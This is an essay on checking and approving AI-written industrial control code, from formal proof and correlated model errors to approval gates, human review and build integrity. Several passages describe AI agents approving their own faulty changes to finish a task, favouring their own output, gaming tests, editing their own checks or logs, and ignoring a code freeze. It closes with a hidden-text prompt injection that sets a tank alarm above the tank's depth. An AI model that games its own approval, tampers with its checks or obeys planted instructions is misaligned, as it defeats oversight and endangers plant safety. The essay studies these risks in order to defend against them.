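Multiplying GPT-5.5's three separate rates gives 7.7%, close to its actual result. The proof rate is the lowest of the three, but even perfect proofs would raise the product to only about 56%, because so many specifications are wrong.

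Proof rates can improve quickly with better tools around the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) combines automatic solvers with proofs in Lean and reports raising its score on VERINA from 15% to 55% with a small computing budget. Its score counts both successful proofs and disproofs, so it isn't directly comparable with o3's. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 7.8% on part of VeriContest using Claude Opus 4.7 and a team of agents, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.5 in the original study. The two studies allowed different numbers of attempts and repairs.

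AI-generated control software that has been formally checked is still hard to find in service. Fakih and colleagues tried LLM4PLC on a model factory, and Liu and colleagues report deploying generated code in several practical scenarios, but neither provides a service record from a plant. The brake system that Salari and colleagues verified is closer to real infrastructure, but the AI helped with proofs for existing code.

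### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

One argument for routine proof is that the verifier rejects invalid proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. An AI system can make a hundred failed attempts before a valid one, and the failures use only computing time. PLC programs also suit the method because many are short and have a fixed set of variables. If a model can supply the invariants that once took an expert days, a site could require a new proof after every edit. For the tank, engineers would write the 200 cm rule and the model of the pump once, then apply them to each new version of the program.

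The opposing argument is that making proofs easier to produce leaves the harder work to whoever writes the specification. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an older method using Claude Opus 4.7, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of its solutions to a set of short programming tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved basic facts about them, such as that they end, and no general claim about their results. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification, though the researchers note that a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference.

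The paper's own system requires the reference, yet 11% to 15% of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests. Most of these failures probably come from specifications that did not capture the task, though faulty tests or tools could also be responsible. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a result of zero or more, so a program that always returns zero passes verification.

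Proof by AI looks worthwhile now for rules that people have already agreed on and will reuse, such as an interlock or a maximum level, at least for programs the tools can handle. A request for a new function is different because someone has to work out what "correct" means, and GPT-5.5 got that right for little more than half of the VeriContest problems. Inadequate specification was also the most common cause of incidents in HSE's old analysis. Still, a ten-line specification is easier to review than several hundred lines of code, so people's remaining work may be smaller even if it is harder.

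### What a proof leaves out

A proof also depends on the translation from the program to the model. *PLC Program Translation for Verification Purposes* (Darvas, Majzik and Blanco Viñuela, 2017) notes that the standard for PLC languages is ambiguous and that manufacturers may resolve the ambiguities differently. A tool can thus verify a program that differs slightly from the one the controller runs. One benchmark listed a safe motor interlock as faulty because a translator had used a value from the previous scan where the controller uses the one just written. More dangerously, an early version of ESBMC-PLC left the timer out of a traffic-light program, so the lights in the model never changed and every safety rule held.

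A proof about a model may not hold for the running program if the compiler treats the code differently. Dantas and colleagues check their translation by comparing one scan of their model with the output of MATIEC, an open-source PLC compiler. Their tool accepted only 115 of 413 programs from public code collections, but all 104 that it could compare agreed. In the main benchmark, 13 of 223 programs disagreed, all because the tool ignored an input that can switch off a user-written block. Agreement with MATIEC doesn't guarantee agreement with a manufacturer's own compiler. Arithmetic can also differ, because Dafny's ordinary whole numbers have no upper limit, while a 16-bit number in a controller can jump from 32,767 to −32,768.

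Proofs about timing need their own assumptions. Dantas and colleagues proved that a certain delay could not exceed 50 milliseconds if scans stayed within their time limit. When one scan in a 10-millisecond task took 40 milliseconds, the delay rose to 80 milliseconds. In the brake study, the model of a timer includes only whether the timer has expired, so a two-second delay and a two-minute delay are modeled the same way.

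Proofs about software also don't cover broken hardware. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 180 cm while the valve is open, the program keeps the valve open and satisfies the 195 cm rule on every scan, even while the tank overflows. Engineers can add a stuck sensor to the plant model, and the checker will then find the overflow, but someone has to think of that failure first. The separate level switch and shut-off valve still have to protect against failures nobody thought of.

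## What goes wrong when the same AI system proposes and approves a change?

If one AI system both writes and checks a change, the same misunderstanding can end up in the program and the check, and the check then passes. One example is a PLCWorld program that Kim and colleagues got from GPT-5.5 running in the Agents4PLC workflow. In this easy task, a gripper must release a part onto a receiver, and an input called X22 turns true once the receiver has the part. The program waited for X22 before opening the gripper, but the receiver can't have the part until the gripper opens, so the program never finished.

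The workflow's formal checks contained the same misreading. The task description had defined X22 correctly, but the explanations attached to two generated properties described it as a sign that the receiver was ready. One property made X22 a condition for opening the gripper. The other required X22 to be true whenever the program ordered the gripper to open before the task was complete. The program satisfied both properties and passed the checks.

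The proof tool could not expose the mistake because its model did not include the plant. In the model, every input could take any value in any scan, so X22 could turn true by itself and the gripper could then open. Even a check that the gripper opens at some point would have passed. In the simulated plant, the gripper stayed shut for all 1,600 scans under each of the three test conditions.

This failure broke no safety rule, and factory staff would soon notice a machine that never moves. But a similar misreading could do harm. Suppose a signal means only that the gripper has received the command to close, and both the program and its check treat it as proof of a firm grip. The lift would then rise with a loose part, and the check would pass. Kim and colleagues offer their case as an example of a mechanism and do not estimate how common it is, which depends on how often a checker makes the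 same mistakes as the author.

### How much a second check can add

Engineers faced this question long before AI systems wrote code, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the versions decides the output. Reviewing a program is a related job, because the reviewer also has to work out what the program should do. A second version or a reviewer doesn't help on any input where it is wrong in the same way as the original program.

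Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, described the effect mathematically. Imagine everyone who could write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version fails on input x. If two versions come from this group at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, the chance that both fail is

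E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate, and its square is the rate at which two authors would fail together if their errors were independent. Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. Two authors who never communicate will therefore still fail together more often than E[θ]², because they struggle with the same inputs.

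Suppose half of all versions fail on 1% of inputs, and one version in a thousand fails on each of the rest. Then

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006, so (E[θ])² ≈ 0.000036

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0025.

The two versions fail together about 70 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. When the first version fails, the second also fails 42% of the time.

A fresh session of the same model is like a second draw from the same group, so this formula applies to it directly. A different model may tend to fail on different inputs. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions written by different methods and showed that such diversity makes joint failures less likely. The table continues the example, with the same average failure rate in every row.

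| Inputs that are hard for the two versions | Chance that both fail on an input |
|---|---|
| All inputs equally hard (independent errors) | 0.000036 |
| The same 1% for both | 0.0025 |
| A different 1% for each | 0.000011 |

In the last row, the two versions do even better than independent ones, because each is reliable where the other is weak. The value of a second model therefore depends on where it fails, and a different name or maker is only indirect evidence of that.

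Adding more reviewers of the same kind does not solve the problem. Suppose a model reviewing the two-second timer that makes the tank overflow misses the danger in nine out of ten reviews. A majority of three fresh sessions would miss it 97% of the time, which is worse than one review. Even if a single objection were enough to block the change, it would still get through 73% of the time. That rule would also block more good changes. If each session wrongly objected to 10% of them, three sessions would block 27%.

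### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

These figures are invented, but a well-known experiment tested the idea on real programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported on 27 programs that students at two American universities had written from one specification. The programs analysed simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told to work alone, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million further inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program.

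The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs (calculated from the researchers' test statistic). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults look like reasonable shortcuts. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this gives the same answer, but the program compared numbers with limited precision, so borderline cases came out differently. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

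About half of the faults affected more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that one reason may be that compilers and tests catch unusual slips more easily and leave the common misconceptions behind. If the same happens with AI-written code, a reviewer that comes after many other checks would mostly face the faults it is least likely to notice.

The result started a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students said that the programmers had worked too casually and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They cited their own study, which used stricter methods. Its developers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

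In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on average only 0.07% of the time, and that the critics had never tested whether failures in their own study were independent. Counting identical faults can't show whether failures are independent, because two programs with different faults may still fail on the same input. A later NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

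Knight and Leveson have the much stronger case on independence, but their data show that redundancy still helped. Groups of three programs that voted failed 0.004% of the time, about an eighteenth of the rate for single programs. In the NASA study, the failure rate fell from 0.6% to 0.02%.

One of the critics, Mark Joseph, also argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if most programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has failed too, since it produces no output. That is right for a running controller, but Joseph's point is stronger at an approval gate, where the site can refuse the change and keep the old program if two checks disagree. Swedish railways used a similar rule during operation, turning signals red when two separately written programs gave different results. This protection is weaker for simple commands, because two programs that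 are both wrong about whether a valve should be open must give the same answer.

### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems from several makers, using the original specification. It paired 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. More than half of these programs then made no errors in a million further tests. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

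Most of the failing programs had the same error. One rule depends on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

Using a different agent helped only a little. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent and 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different agents. Each agent's programs came mostly from one maker's models, so this roughly compares same-maker pairs with different-maker pairs.

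Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, which they take as strong support for the method. The average fell largely because a single bad program had caused more than half of all the failures, and the other programs outvoted it. Voting did not remove the errors that programs shared, so the count at the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419, which was also the most failures in any group.

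None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so any of them would have exposed the circle mistake in another program. A better checker can be more useful than one that is merely different. But the experiment used a single specification, published decades ago. An engineer with a new control task would not know in advance which agent had avoided a similar mistake.

### How far language models share errors

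A larger study covers more kinds of programs but mostly older or smaller models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming contest problems to 12 models. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, simulated votes among the rest, and compared the improvement from voting with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

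Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even though one prompt style asked for unconventional solutions. Telling a fresh session of the same model to "think like a sceptical reviewer" may therefore not change its errors much.

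On ordinary inputs, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. The share rose to 72% on difficult edge cases such as maximum sizes, where control programs also tend to go wrong.

There is also evidence of shared errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related. A buyer who chooses a second supplier may therefore get a very similar model without knowing it.

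The evidence is mixed on whether this problem grows as models improve. In the multiple-choice data, more accurate models more often gave the same wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for company and model family. Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). But in the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The multiple-choice measure is whether models choose the same wrong answer, while the programming measure is whether their programs fail the same tests. Any mistakes in the multiple-choice answer key would also make accurate models look alike, because they would agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. The programming result is more relevant to control code, though neither study used PLC programs.

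### Which checker shares the fewest mistakes?

The evidence supports a rough ranking of checkers, from most to least similar to the author.

| Checker | Evidence about shared errors |
|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh session | Votes among programs from one model gained about a quarter of what independent errors would allow (Nogueira and colleagues) |
| Another model from the same maker | Sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by 2 to 7 percentage points (Kim, Garg and colleagues) |
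| A model from another maker | 55% of failing pairs from different agents failed on identical inputs, against 65% within one agent (Ron and colleagues) |
| A checker that is not a language model | The plant simulation exposed the X22 mistake, but the proof tool with AI-written properties did not (Kim and colleagues) |

The first three rows differ less than one might hope. A fresh session removes a wrong assumption introduced in the earlier conversation, but not one that comes from training. A model from another developer has a better chance of reading a signal correctly, and a site can improve that chance by comparing how both models fail on the site's past tasks.

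A simulator or proof tool works from rules and a plant model that someone supplies, so it can't misread a plain-English description. But if the AI system that proposed the change also supplies the rules and model, its misunderstanding carries over into the check, as happened with X22. The benefit of a conventional checker therefore depends on getting them from another source, such as the manufacturer's timing data for a valve.

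### Shared mistakes and rewards for finishing

These failures can all occur without a motive. The explanations attached to the X22 properties suggest that the system had misunderstood the signal. An AI system may also approve its own change because approval finishes the task. Developers often train models by rewarding completed tasks, and an operator may tell an agent to keep working until a change is released. If the agent also controls the approval, it can reach that goal fastest by reviewing the change leniently.

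Some evidence makes it plausible that an AI system would approve its own faulty change. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models prefer their own output when they act as judges, and many later studies used a separate model as judge to avoid this bias. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show that a model may exploit its tests instead of doing the task. Approving its own faulty work would be another way for a model to get the same reward.

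A model can appear to favour similar models when they only share its errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because their wrong answers were marked correct when they matched the judge's. It understated the accuracy of stronger models. The judge could not have favoured any model, because it only answered the questions and never saw whose work was being marked.

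These studies do not measure whether a model reviews control code more leniently when approval completes its own task. To distinguish favouritism from a shared misunderstanding, researchers could give a model the same faulty programs in many sessions, varying whether they tell it that the program is its own and whether approval ends the task. Missing more faults under either condition would point to favouritism, while a shared misunderstanding would be the better explanation if the model missed the same faults throughout.

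Favouritism and misread signals also need different remedies. Hiding who wrote a change, or not crediting the reviewer when it is released, could reduce favouritism but would not correct a misread signal. A model from a different maker might read the signal correctly, but it could be just as lenient if its operator also rewards it for finishing. A reviewer rewarded for every objection may instead learn to object to sound programs.

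### When an imperfect reviewer is enough

Supporters of AI review can fairly reply that a reviewer doesn't have to be independent to be useful. Voting reduced failures in every experiment described here, even though the errors overlapped. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the share of unsolved problems fell by a quarter, from 12% to 9%. AI reviews are also cheap enough to run on every edit.

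That argument holds if the review is added before simulation and the other tests, and nobody weakens those tests because of it, since every fault the review finds is then a gain. An AI review may be enough by itself for a change that can't affect the equipment's behaviour, such as the wording of a help page. It is not enough if the change affects a safety function, or if the review replaces the only check whose errors come from a different source, such as a simulation based on measured valve times.

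The gain can also disappear if a site uses the time saved to make more changes. If a reviewer catches half of all faulty changes but the site makes twice as many changes of the same quality, just as many faulty ones reach the plant as before.

A reviewer's verdicts may be less informative than they appear. In PLCWorld, Agents4PLC's formal check accepted its programs for 11 tasks, and they succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated cases. The three failures are probably the three conditions of the X22 task. For another 14 tasks, the workflow ran out of plans while its check still reported a violation, yet those programs succeeded in 49 of 53 cases. Both groups succeeded in about 92% of cases. The tasks differed, so this is not a clean comparison, but it gives little reason to treat either verdict as decisive. The check timed out on another 69 tasks. SemaPLC's own compiler and runtime checks passed its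 programs for 89 tasks, but these programs succeeded in only 58% of cases and broke a safety rule in 20%.

A site can measure its reviewer by giving it a mix of correct programs and programs with known faults, then counting missed faults and false alarms. Faults from the author model's own failed programs give a fairer test than faults inserted at random, because the reviewer may miss more of them. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its programs wrong, and the reviewer misses 10% of the faults that engineers have inserted at random. The site might expect only 1% of all programs to be faulty and still pass. But if the reviewer misses 42% of the faults that the author model really makes, as in the worked example, the figure is about 4%.

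Such a test can support only modest claims. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that expert judgement is too weak to justify it instead. A site can count how many known faults an AI reviewer catches, but it can't multiply two small error rates to claim a high SIL.

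## Who or what should approve a change?

An approval gate can be a program, a person or both. A program can reliably confirm that every required check has run on the exact version about to be released, but it can't tell whether those checks test for the right thing. People sometimes can, but they miss many faults in work that looks finished, and AI systems now write changes faster than people can read them. It therefore makes sense for a program to enforce the checks and for people to review only the changes that could do harm. The AI system that proposes a change should not control how the checks are enforced or which changes people review.

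### SemaPLC's gate

SemaPLC, built by Tu and colleagues, uses the first kind of gate. An AI agent writes and repairs the PLC program, and conventional software around it, called the harness, decides when the work is complete. The harness requires three checks: a review of the program against the written requirement, a compilation within the whole project, and a test run with chosen inputs.

1. The agent looks up the project's existing variables and function blocks, then writes a first version.
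2. Each required check produces a verdict. The harness compares it with the log of the tools that the agent actually used, and if the log doesn't support a claimed pass, the check counts as not done.
3. If a check fails, the agent receives the error messages and tries a repair. Each check allows at most two repairs, and rewriting the program does not reset the count.
4. Any edit cancels every verdict, including the passes, and all the checks must run again.
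5. Before delivery, the harness calculates the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. It must match the hash of the file that last compiled successfully. The harness also looks for leftover test code and for a record of the test run.
6. If the repairs or the overall budget run out first, the harness returns the task as incomplete and lists the unresolved checks.

The fourth step is the most useful one for control code. Suppose the agent's tank program passes every check, and the agent then adds the two-second timer. The earlier passes would remain valid in a looser process, but SemaPLC cancels them all, so nobody has to trust the agent's assessment that the edit was too small to matter.

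The test run uses a separate copy of the program with extra code for forcing inputs, so the hash links the delivered file to a successful compilation but not to the test. Only the session's records link the file to the test.

In one task, a refinery controller had to use a value of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed. An early version compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. The test run exposed the error, the agent corrected it, and the new version passed a new round of checks.

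### What the gate achieved, and what it left to the agent

On the 117 formally checked tasks, SemaPLC's average pass rate over seven models was 72.6%, against 63.9% for the best competing tool. A task counted as passed if 80% of its properties were proved. Tu and colleagues also adapted 65 tasks from ABB's plant descriptions and ran the resulting code inside complete projects. The runtime score, out of 100, measures how many output signals matched those of a hidden reference program in up to six scenarios. SemaPLC averaged 52.2 and the best competitor 31.4. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, the gap narrowed to 65.4 against 63.6. The score leaves out alarm and fault outputs, which would matter a great deal in a plant.

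The researchers added the checks one at a time with a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The runtime score rose from 23.1 with no checks to 30.3 with the requirement review, 43.7 after adding compilation and 54.1 after adding the test run, while the amount of text processed nearly quadrupled. Even with all three checks, 24.4% of the compared outputs had wrong values, mostly in scenarios where a sensor reading was outside its limits.

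These averages combine programs that the gate accepted with those it returned as incomplete, so they don't show how often the gate was wrong to accept a program. Of the programs that had passed SemaPLC's own checks, 58% succeeded in PLCWorld, which is a less favorable result.

Several of the researchers work at KUKA, a robot maker that uses SemaPLC in its engineering software. According to KUKA's internal project reports, the tool cut PLC development time by 45% on average, but the paper doesn't explain how the projects measured this. One engineer described finishing a customer's programs in a day. He was speaking before commissioning, so his account doesn't show how the code behaved on site.

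The agent remains responsible for reviewing the program against the requirement, using a checklist that developers wrote, and for writing the test scenarios and their expected results. As Tu and colleagues acknowledge, the program and the test can therefore share a misreading of the requirement, which the gate would not detect. Plant tests and commissioning by engineers still come afterwards.

### More changes than people can review

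In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026), a person approves changes instead. The paper's PLC assistant has four levels of access: advice, code, compilation and deployment. The engineer has to start each compilation and confirm each deployment. In the paper's example, a small machine that sorts metal discs, the engineer loads the program straight after it compiles. The confirmation prevents an unwanted deployment, but an engineer who has seen only a compiler message knows little about what the program will do.

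Ordinary software companies show what happens to human review as the volume of code changes grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that sells online customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) merged, or accepted, per engineer. The table's starting figure for pull requests is the average for early 2025.

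| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company also had more active developers, so total output more than tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

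He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of changes that reverted (undid) earlier ones was also flat or slightly lower. These rates are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a flat rate across twice as many changes still means more bad changes, and reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times the level before AI use.

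A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a change and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy. The researchers point out that revert rates miss undetected defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Measured by revert rate, the tank's two-second timer would count as a success every month until the inlet ran at full flow.

Findings from elsewhere are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between the review rates of AI-assisted and other changes. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests it had more to do with who submitted the changes than with AI itself. Human comments per line of code declined, however. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in its open-source sample, most pull requests written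 jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), by contrast, the typical project reviewed nearly all its changes.

The projects that skipped reviews in that last study seemed to choose which changes to review by perceived risk. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 41% of their refactorings (changes meant to preserve behaviour) and 25% of their bug fixes. That order would be dangerous for control software. If tests are used to decide what reaches the plant, changes to them should get at least as much attention as changes to the program. A refactoring that swaps two lines can also alter what happens within a scan, as in the shift register example.

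### How many faults do reviewers find?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A confident reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that code is correct.

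A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The groups are small and most participants were intermediate programmers, so the exact rates won't apply in a control room. If the pattern holds, though, reviewers will be least alert after a series of correct changes.

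This fits what researchers call automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two forms: following wrong advice and overlooking problems that the tool did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen with one button to accept a change and a long form to reject it would encourage reviewers to let errors through.

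AI reviews can also influence human reviewers. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers who started from an automated review kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the places it highlighted, which could lead them to overlook faults elsewhere. They saved no time by starting from the reviews, which GPT-4 had generated. Current models are much better at finding faults, but a more accurate reviewer might also make people less likely to look for faults themselves.

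Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% within its first five comments, up from 47.7% for a model five months older. It found 64.2% of the bugs that had gone unnoticed until after the merge, which is a strong argument for using AI reviewers in addition to people. Results were up to 25.5% worse on a company's private code, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project, as it does in much plant software.

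A review process that catches more faults can also reject more good work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) combined automatic checks with a separate AI reviewer and stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. Without the reviewer, most of the defects got through. But the model chosen as reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 sound changes. A plant could tolerate that many false rejections for its protection functions, though engineers would soon learn to override the reviewer on routine changes.

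### Does senior sign-off help?

Some companies might ask a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted work, but the most widely reported example is disputed. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail technology group planned to require senior approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. It says it did make peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the December 2025 incident with its Kiro tool, but The Stack notes that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer.

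The Python experiment gives the idea some support. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, and the advanced group still missed more than two faults in five. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For control code, the right senior person is someone who knows the equipment, and a site may have only one or two such people.

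Reviewers' time limits how many changes a site can safely accept. ABB's researchers estimated a median of 42.8 minutes to review one section of control logic. At that rate, an engineer with three hours a day for reviews could handle about four sections. If an agent submits 20 in a day, the engineer has nine minutes for each. A site should therefore cap the number of changes waiting for approval so that a long queue doesn't lead to rushed reviews.

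### What a reviewer of control code needs

Small, single-purpose changes are easier to judge. The AI reviewers that Yang, He and colleagues tested did worse on large and mixed changes, and people also struggle when one submission alters a valve's timing, renames variables and tidies the comments. The agent should submit these changes separately. Sites may have to enforce this, since a study by He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests were larger than others, with a median of 66 changed lines against 41.

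The reviewer also needs to know which hazards the change could affect and what protection would remain. For the tank's timer, the hazard is an overflow, and the remaining protection is the separate level switch and shut-off valve. This information is in the site's hazard analysis, not in a list of changed lines. Someone other than the agent should maintain the record of which variables are involved in each hazard.

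The next item is a trace to the requirement, which links the changed lines to the rule they are supposed to satisfy. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers found between 0% and 100% of planted bugs, depending partly on how obscure the relevant rule was. In one case, all five reviews criticized an unrelated assumption and declared a wrong calculation correct. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule can't see the violation. The trace also needs checking. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that people may accept a convincing but wrong link that an AI system generated, and that the error then affects every later step.

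Finally, the reviewer should see both the old and new versions run against a simulated plant. For the timer, the simulation would show a peak of 196.2 cm before the change and 200.2 cm after it, against a requirement of 198 cm. These figures would help the reviewer more than a long written explanation. Kim and colleagues note that Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric already sell tools for testing programs on equipment models, so many sites would not have to build their own.

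The order of the review steps also matters. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI system's advice if they decide before seeing it, and that explanations reduce over-reliance only when they are easy to check. The reviewer could first write down how the change should affect the peak level, then look at the simulation, and read the agent's summary last.

### Keeping the agent away from its own gate

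An approval check gives no protection if the agent can rewrite it. SemaPLC's comparison of claims with logs works only if the agent cannot edit the logs. Its tools also let the agent load programs and force inputs, which is reasonable on a test system but dangerous if the tools can reach a live controller. Separation of rights means dividing the powers to change the check, edit logs, load programs and force inputs among different people or systems.

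| What needs protecting | Who should control it | What an agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance tests and plant model | Engineers responsible for the process | Shorten the simulated valve's closing time |
| Gate rules | A separate safety or quality team | Make the overflow test optional |
| Signing key | A build service that the agent cannot log into | Release a program that nobody approved |
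| Logs | A store that accepts new entries but no edits | Remove the record of a failed test |
| Connection to the live controller | A loading service that accepts only approved files | Skip the gate altogether |

The agent may still suggest a new test or point out a bad rule, but that suggestion should be approved separately from the program that would benefit from it. Permissions have to enforce these restrictions, because an agent can ignore an instruction not to touch the tests, just as Replit's agent ignored a code freeze.

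### From the approved file to the running program

People usually approve source code, but a controller runs the translated version. Several things can go wrong between the two.

A signed build gives some assurance that the controller is running the approved code. A separate build service fetches the approved source, compiles it and calculates the hash of the result. It then signs the hash with a secret key, and the controller or loading service checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone alters the file afterwards, the check fails. The signature confirms where the file came from, but it doesn't show that the program is safe, for example that it won't overflow a tank.

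Build provenance is a signed record of how the build service made a file, including the source version, compiler, libraries and build machine. For AI-written code, the change record should also name the model and the documents it used. If a compiler or model later turns out to be faulty, the site can find every controller affected. SLSA, an open framework for software supply chains, requires at its third build level that build steps have no access to the key that signs the provenance record. An agent that writes the build script then could not forge the record.

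Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why even perfect source code may not be enough. He described a compiler with two hidden additions. The first inserted a secret password whenever the compiler compiled the login program. The second inserted both additions again whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself. The attacker could then delete both from the compiler's source. Anyone who inspected the source of either program would find nothing wrong, yet every new copy of the login program would have the secret password.

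A build service with a compromised compiler would sign the bad program and record its provenance accurately. Repeating the build on a second machine can reveal that one machine has been altered, but it won't expose a bad compiler that both machines use. Building with a second, unrelated compiler is a stronger check, though a PLC's maker may offer only one. If so, it matters more to test the finished program on the real controller and to keep agents from changing compilers and libraries.

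The last comparison is between the approved program and the one the controller is running. They can differ for innocent reasons, such as an engineer's urgent edit that nobody recorded. A service can read the program back from the controller at regular intervals and compare hashes. It should also compare settings, since a changed closing level, such as 195 cm instead of 190 cm, might be stored outside the program.

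This reading of the controller's code must not depend on the computer that loaded it. Stuxnet, the malicious software discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, replaced a file in Siemens's engineering software so that engineers inspecting the controller from an infected computer saw the original code while altered code ran. An AI agent with full control of an engineer's computer could also make altered code appear to match the original, deliberately or through a software fault.

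### Instructions hidden in documents

Engineering agents read control narratives, manuals, code comments and suppliers' data sheets. A language model receives this material in the same form as the engineer's request, so text in a document can work as a command. Attacks that exploit this are usually called indirect prompt injection.

Suppose a supplier's data sheet contains a line of white text on a white background that tells any AI system to set the tank's high-level alarm to 205 cm and use the same figure in the test. The tank is 200 cm deep, so the alarm would never sound. SemaPLC's agent writes its test scenarios from the requirement, so if an attacker altered the requirement, the program and its test could both be wrong in the same way. A second AI reviewer that read the same document might follow the same instruction.

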